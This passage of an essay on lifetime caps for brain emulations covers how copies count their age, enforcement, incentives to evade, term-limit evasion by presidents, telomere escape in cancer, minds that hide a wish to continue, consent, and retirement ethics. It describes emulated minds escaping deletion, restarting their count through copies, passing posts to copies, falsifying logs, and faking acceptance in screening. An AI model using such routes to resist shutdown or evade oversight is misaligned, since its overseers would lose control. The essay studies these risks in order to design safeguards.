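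A reset avoids part of the loss from forcing out good officials. The second-term governors did better because voters had selected them, because they had learned on the job, or both, and the data cannot separate the two. An operator who resets a well-tested copy keeps the benefit of selection but loses the learning. The operator could measure how much the learning was worth by comparing fresh copies with experienced ones from the same lineage, with neither group facing another term.

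A copy that runs for a very short time has hardly any future of its own to protect. A guard who runs for one day, as in Shulman's proposal, is always close to the end of her run, so promises of later rewards can influence her only through her concern for other copies, and her loyalty has to come from her values. Testers can examine her under those conditions, because every test day is also a last day. With a cap of fifty subjective years, they could learn how a copy behaves at the end only by running some copies for the full fifty years and staging temptations in the final months, when the copies have the least reason to pretend.

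## Evasion of a cap, enforcement, and reasons to accept it

The evidence about final terms and last rounds comes from people who knew when the end would be. An emulated mind's end date depends on how a rule counts its age, so anyone who wants a later date can argue for a different way of counting without challenging the cap.

### How old is a new copy?

Under a cap of 100 subjective years, an operator could save an emulation that has run for 99 years and start two copies from the saved state. Each copy would have one year left if it inherited its source's age, but 100 years if its count started again at zero.

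A rule could also divide the remaining time among the copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who duplicated themselves might similarly have to share their voting power with their duplicates, so that nobody could win an election by making the most copies. The table shows what each rule would allow once the operator has saved a copy of the 99-year-old mind.

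| How the rule counts | Time for each of two copies | Time for each of 1,000 copies | Total for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From zero | 100 years | 100 years | 100,000 years |
| Inherited age | 1 year | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| Shared time | 6 months | about 9 hours | 1 year |

If each new copy's count starts at zero, a cap doesn't limit how far a mind can move from its tested state. Making copies share the allowed time does limit this, but it rules out most of the copying that would make emulations productive. A cap serves its purpose best when each copy inherits the count of the mind it was copied from, because this limits each mind's experience and still lets a thousand copies work side by side.

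An inherited count still needs a starting point. Under a hundred-year cap, the engineer scanned at forty has sixty years left if the count starts at her birth and a hundred if it starts at the scan. A cap meant to prevent rigidity should probably count from birth, because her first forty years also formed her habits. A cap meant to limit value drift should count from the day testers approved her. Counting from birth would encourage operators to scan younger people, whose values are less settled.

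Some minds would have no obvious point from which to count their lifetime. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, whose first state averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers run and adjust her for several million subjective years before she can think coherently, and for about ten million more before they let customers use her. Her performance drops drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. Emma is over ten million years old if the adjustments count as experience, and under a hundred if only the time since her last reset counts. The lower figure would satisfy almost any cap, although her makers have changed her beyond recognition.

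### What an enforcer would have to know

To apply an inherited count, an enforcer would have to know which programs are emulations, how much subjective time each has run, and which saved state it came from. The enforcer would have to measure subjective time by counting simulated seconds. Calendar time wouldn't work because speeds vary, and processor time would be a poor measure because a more efficient program gets more experience out of the same hardware. In a model that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, like the one in the 2026 memo, a subjective year takes about 316 billion steps. A program can easily log its steps, but whoever controls the hardware can change the log.

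An employer that owned its hardware would keep the records used to limit its own workers' lifetimes. A hosting company would have less at stake in any one worker, but it would earn rent for as long as the worker ran. A government could inspect both, though it might run the oldest and most trusted minds. If regulators needed emulated police, as Shulman suggests, someone would have to track the officers' subjective years too. The joint inspection teams he proposes for treaties could help, because rival lineages have little reason to approve each other's false records.

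Early emulations would be fairly easy to watch, since few organisations could hide a fleet of 20,000 processors. A compressed model running on one machine would be much easier to hide. Saved states are harder to control than running minds, because they are only data. An enforcer can confirm that a copy has stopped, but can't prove that nobody kept its saved state to run later in a country without a cap.

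### Who would want a longer run?

An emulation may want to evade a cap on its subjective lifetime. Shulman expects that an emulation concerned for its own survival would rather escape than accept deletion.

An employer's interest in avoiding the cap depends on how many copies of a worker it needs. Suppose training takes 20 years and the cap is 25. An employer who needs a single worker pays for 25 years and gets five years of work. An employer who needs a thousand can train one, save it and start a thousand copies with five years left each, so training makes up only 0.4 percent of the years it pays for. A cap adds little to the cost of common jobs but a lot to the cost of unique ones, such as running a government or leading a large research project. Pressure for exemptions would be strongest in those unique jobs, where value drift would also do the most harm.

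Competition between countries is another incentive. Shulman argues that national rules on emulations could impose large economic costs. If economies double every few weeks, a country with looser rules could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to avoid this, or the leading country might spread its own values, by force if necessary. He concludes that only some form of global governance could hold back these pressures, and he calls it a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-maker.

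How fast a capped country would fall behind depends on the growth rate. Suppose two economies start equal, the uncapped one doubles every month, and the cap makes each doubling of the other take 10 percent longer. After two years, the uncapped economy is 4.5 times as large. If the uncapped economy doubled every ten years instead, it would be only about 1 percent larger after two years. Anyone who shares Caplan's doubts about monthly doubling should therefore doubt that competition would quickly destroy a cap.

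The argument also assumes that the cap is expensive. Hanson expects employers to stop using most workers after one or a few subjective centuries, so competing countries would gain little by abolishing a 200-year cap. A one-year cap to limit value drift could be expensive, but it would barely affect the superorganisms that Shulman expects to dominate an unregulated market, because their members already run briefly and accept deletion. The burden would fall on their competitors, the emulations who want long lives. A strict cap could therefore help the superorganisms take over sooner.

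### Presidents who reached their limit

Presidential term limits show how powerful people respond to a fixed limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 terms that expired in 106 countries from 2000 onwards and found 60 attempts to get round the limit, 40 of them successful. It put the share of incumbents who tried at about one third, although 60 out of 234 is closer to a quarter. It also estimated that, outside the strongest democracies, about half of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay.

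The table gives their counts by main method, with a possible equivalent for emulations.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Equivalent for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Raise the cap |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Treat a copy or altered mind as new |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Obtain a ruling that some years do not count |
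| Install a placeholder | 6 | 2 | Hand the post to another copy |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | Postpone the end because of an emergency |

Restarting the count worked in all five cases, though that is too few to show that it always would. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) describes a prominent example from Russia, where constitutional changes in 2020 limited presidents to two terms but ignored the terms Vladimir Putin had already served, so he could remain in office until 2036. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a new constitution to restart his count and won a third term in 2020, but the army removed him the following year.

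Presidents who tried to evade term limits by installing a placeholder usually failed, because it is hard to choose a successor they can control. An emulation could hand the post to a copy of itself, which would be a far more reliable ally. A limit on time in a role should therefore cover the emulation's whole lineage, and related roles as well. Grothe and Vaughan report that Togo's Faure Gnassingbé kept power under a 2024 constitution by taking a new post with sweeping authority and no term limit.

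None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to the clarity of term limits, since "anyone who can count" can see a violation. They note that China's government routinely violates the constitution's free speech clause without amending it, but did amend the limit on presidential terms. A cap in subjective years is just as precise, but the public can't see an emulation's log. Publishing each copy's age and ancestry would give a cap some of the same protection.

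Public resistance caused most of the failed evasions that Versteeg and colleagues recorded. Courts played a part in 30 percent of the successful ones, and Colombia's constitutional court was the only national court in the study that stopped an attempt. In 2024, with strong public support, Senegal's Constitutional Council also blocked a president from delaying an election. Human protesters might be too slow to stop an emulation. If they took a month to organise, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would gain 83 subjective years. Effective resistance would probably have to come from minds running at a similar speed, such as younger candidates for the same post.

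These leaders are a poor guide to ordinary emulated workers. A president commands many of the officials who are supposed to enforce the limit, while a worker normally commands nobody and may not control the hardware it runs on. Grothe and Vaughan count at least 36 countries where the current head of state has changed the rules or benefited from a change, and report that more than 85 percent of these presidents govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". The comparison fits an emulated ruler much better, though it may understate that ruler's motive to stay, because a copy facing deletion would lose its life as well as its office.

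### Cells that run out of divisions

Most cells in the human body can divide only a limited number of times. Their chromosomes end in protective stretches of DNA called telomeres, which shorten when the cell divides. Once the telomeres are too short, the cell normally stops dividing for good. In the early 1960s, the biologist Leonard Hayflick found that human cells in a dish stopped after roughly 40 to 60 divisions. Both daughter cells inherit the shortened telomeres, so the count carries over to them. The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm are an exception, because they rebuild their telomeres with an enzyme called telomerase. Each generation can therefore start afresh, much as an emulated mind can from a saved state.

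This limit helps suppress tumours, because many abnormal cells run out of divisions before they acquire all the mutations that a dangerous cancer needs. The limit also gives a large advantage to any cell that escapes it. Roughly nine in ten human cancers have switched telomerase on, and many of the others lengthen their telomeres another way. Abnormal cells that keep dividing with very short telomeres damage their chromosomes. Most die, but the damage can help a few survivors become malignant.

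A cap on emulations could similarly stop nearly all long runs and still let a lineage that evaded it become dominant. If a billion copies obeyed the cap and their number stayed constant, a lineage that began with one escaped copy and doubled every month would outnumber them after thirty months. Limits on copying would therefore matter as much as limits on age.

We can't use the analogy to estimate how often emulations would escape. Cells escape through chance mutations among trillions of cells, whereas an emulation could plan its escape, perhaps with help from its employer. A regulator can also study an evasion and change the rule. Unlike a tumour, a copy that outlived its cap without multiplying might harm nobody.

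### Which minds a cap would favour

A cap would change which people operators choose to copy. Some people might accept a fixed end because they care little about the future. Copies of them would appeal to an employer that only wanted to avoid complaints, especially for short jobs without a retirement. But in their last years, these copies would have little reason to maintain equipment, train successors or start the ten-year project described earlier.

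Others might accept being ended because they identify with their lineage. Shulman compares them to a soldier who would give her life for her country, and might do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Some may not regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But the survey covers only a duplicate that continues from where the person left off, whereas a reset copy's replacement has none of its recent memories.

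People who identify with their lineage aren't short-sighted, because they would start the ten-year project for a successor's benefit. The shared reputation described earlier would favour such people, and so would letting later copies benefit from earlier copies' work. Shulman adds that a person who cared only about her own future selves would want them to care equally about one another, so she might welcome training that strengthened this mutual concern.

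This loyalty could be dangerous to outsiders. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Self-concerned citizens would each face a 90 percent chance of death. But a superorganism could replace the dead with new copies, and Shulman argues that it would see these deaths as no worse than everyday deletion. A society of minds that had learned to treat their own ending as routine might therefore be harder to deter from war.

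A cap could also favour minds that hide their wish to continue. Suppose an employer interviews 1,000 people and rejects anyone who objects to deletion after fifty years. A hundred sincerely accept it. The other 900 want to continue, and a tenth of them can hide it. Of the 190 people who pass the interview, 90, or 47 percent, are hiding their wish to continue. If the employer chooses one at random and makes a million copies, there is a 47 percent chance that the entire workforce will want to escape.

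Offering slow retirement would reduce the need to lie. If 600 of the 900 found it acceptable, and a tenth of the remaining 300 could hide their objection, 730 people would pass the interview and only 4 percent of them would be hiding anything. These numbers are invented, but when a test punishes honest objections, liars will make up a larger share of those who pass if few people can honestly accept the terms.

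People may be able to hide an ambition just by staying silent about it. Versteeg and colleagues recount how Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, did not say whether he wanted another term while his supporters petitioned for one and amended the constitution. He accepted only after the amendment passed, and presented his decision as a response to the people's request.

### Agreeing before the copy exists

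The most natural way to justify a cap is to ask the person to agree to it before making the copy, as in the contracts Hanson favours. The engineer could agree to fifty years' work followed by retirement, and every copy of her would remember agreeing. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that such contracts would favour people who take them peacefully, but probably much less strongly than a superorganism's demand for complete devotion would.

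The difficulty is that a much older version of the engineer has to keep the promise. When Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in 1986, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power". Grothe and Vaughan note that he is still president forty years later, after parliament removed first the two-term limit and then the age limit. He may have been insincere in 1986, or he may have changed his mind. A cap against value drift has to work in both cases. If copies can withdraw their consent, the cap will fail for those whose values have changed, which are the ones it is meant to stop. If they can't, the operator will be acting on consent that is decades out of date.

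Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment. Consent should be informed, but her makers have to deceive her to test her. They also shape her wishes before she can agree to anything, and her psychology changes so much that agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee agreement later. Bradley and Saad compare her case to donating a kidney to a stranger, which demands stronger proof of consent than routine treatment because the donor does not benefit. Scanning one willing adult would avoid part of this problem, because the volunteer would have had her own values before anyone adjusted her.

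Operators might instead engineer minds to welcome the cap. Shulman and Bostrom think such engineering could be less troubling for digital minds than for human children. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default. An engineered mind might also lack the buried wishes that could make a person miserable. Neither point applies well to emulations, because the scanned person's own preferences are an obvious default, and her wish to live might survive beneath whatever the operator added.

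### A retirement that someone will honour

A copy has less to fear from slow retirement than from deletion, so it might be easier to remove from a post. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them come back later. A retired emulation could also hope to return to full speed. Allowing a return is risky, though. In Russia, Putin obeyed a limit on consecutive terms in 2008 by becoming prime minister, returned to the presidency in 2012 and later escaped the limit altogether. An operator that let retirees return should therefore test them again and keep them out of their old posts.

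A promise of retirement means little if the operator can break it unnoticed. The records needed to enforce the cap could help, because an inspector who can check how long a copy worked can also check whether it is still running in retirement. Giving several parties control of the hardware would make it harder for any one of them to delete the retirees. Younger minds might also defend the arrangement, since they would expect to depend on it later. Versteeg and colleagues describe a similar effect in autocracies, where term limits assure ambitious politicians of a chance at the top job, giving them less reason to plot coups.

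Governments could also tax deletion. Bradley and Saad suggest taxing any use of AI systems that would be mistreatment if the systems matter morally. A deletion tax would encourage retirement if it cost more than endowing a retiree, which would be cheap under Hanson's assumptions.

### What operators might owe the minds they cap

Deletion may deprive a copy of much even if it has already lived for decades. Shulman and Bostrom note that mature digital minds capable of very long lives could last only briefly because newer minds would earn more on the same hardware. If dying young is bad because of the years it takes away, these minds might have an especially strong claim to more time or to compensation. They argue that subjective years are the right measure of that loss, so a fast copy that ends after a calendar week could already have had a long life.

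If death is also bad in itself, shorter runs are worse because they cause more deaths. A hundred subjective years of hardware time can support one mind for a century, with one death at the end, or 36,525 copies for a day each. The short runs that best prevent value drift would then be by far the worst morally. Someone who regards all the copies as one person would see only a series of lost days. Shulman compares this to waking with no memory of a night of drinking. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person.

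Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which Emma's makers probably wrong her, and several apply to caps. Deleting copies may be wrongful destruction, and undoing their development may wrongfully stunt them. Enforcement also requires surveillance, even if minds are retired to slow speeds instead of deleted. Saving copies without running them is not clearly a solution either, because someone would have to ensure that later owners did not destroy the saved states.

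An operator might reply that deleting old copies is self-defence. Bradley and Saad compare this to killing innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe if misused, and add that the copies' makers created the danger. Their objection is strong against deleting a copy that has done nothing wrong, but much weaker against removing it from a powerful post, such as guarding a data centre, because nobody has a right to hold such a post forever.

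They also reject the excuse that less ethical rivals would otherwise win. If every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race that each feared. Shulman argues that competing countries might abandon protections for emulations, but this does not mean they would be justified in doing so.

Some people, including Caplan, doubt that emulations would be conscious. Bradley and Saad answer that Emma's treatment would need a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's, because so many copies would run for so long.

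Shulman and Bostrom propose testing an arrangement by asking whether we would accept it for non-digital minds in a similar situation. A limit on time in a role passes this test fairly easily, because people already accept fixed terms and compulsory retirement in some jobs, but killing people at a fixed age does not pass. Resets are harder to judge, because their closest human equivalent is amnesia. Many people would risk losing the memory of one day for a good enough reason, but losing fifty years would erase most of an adult life.
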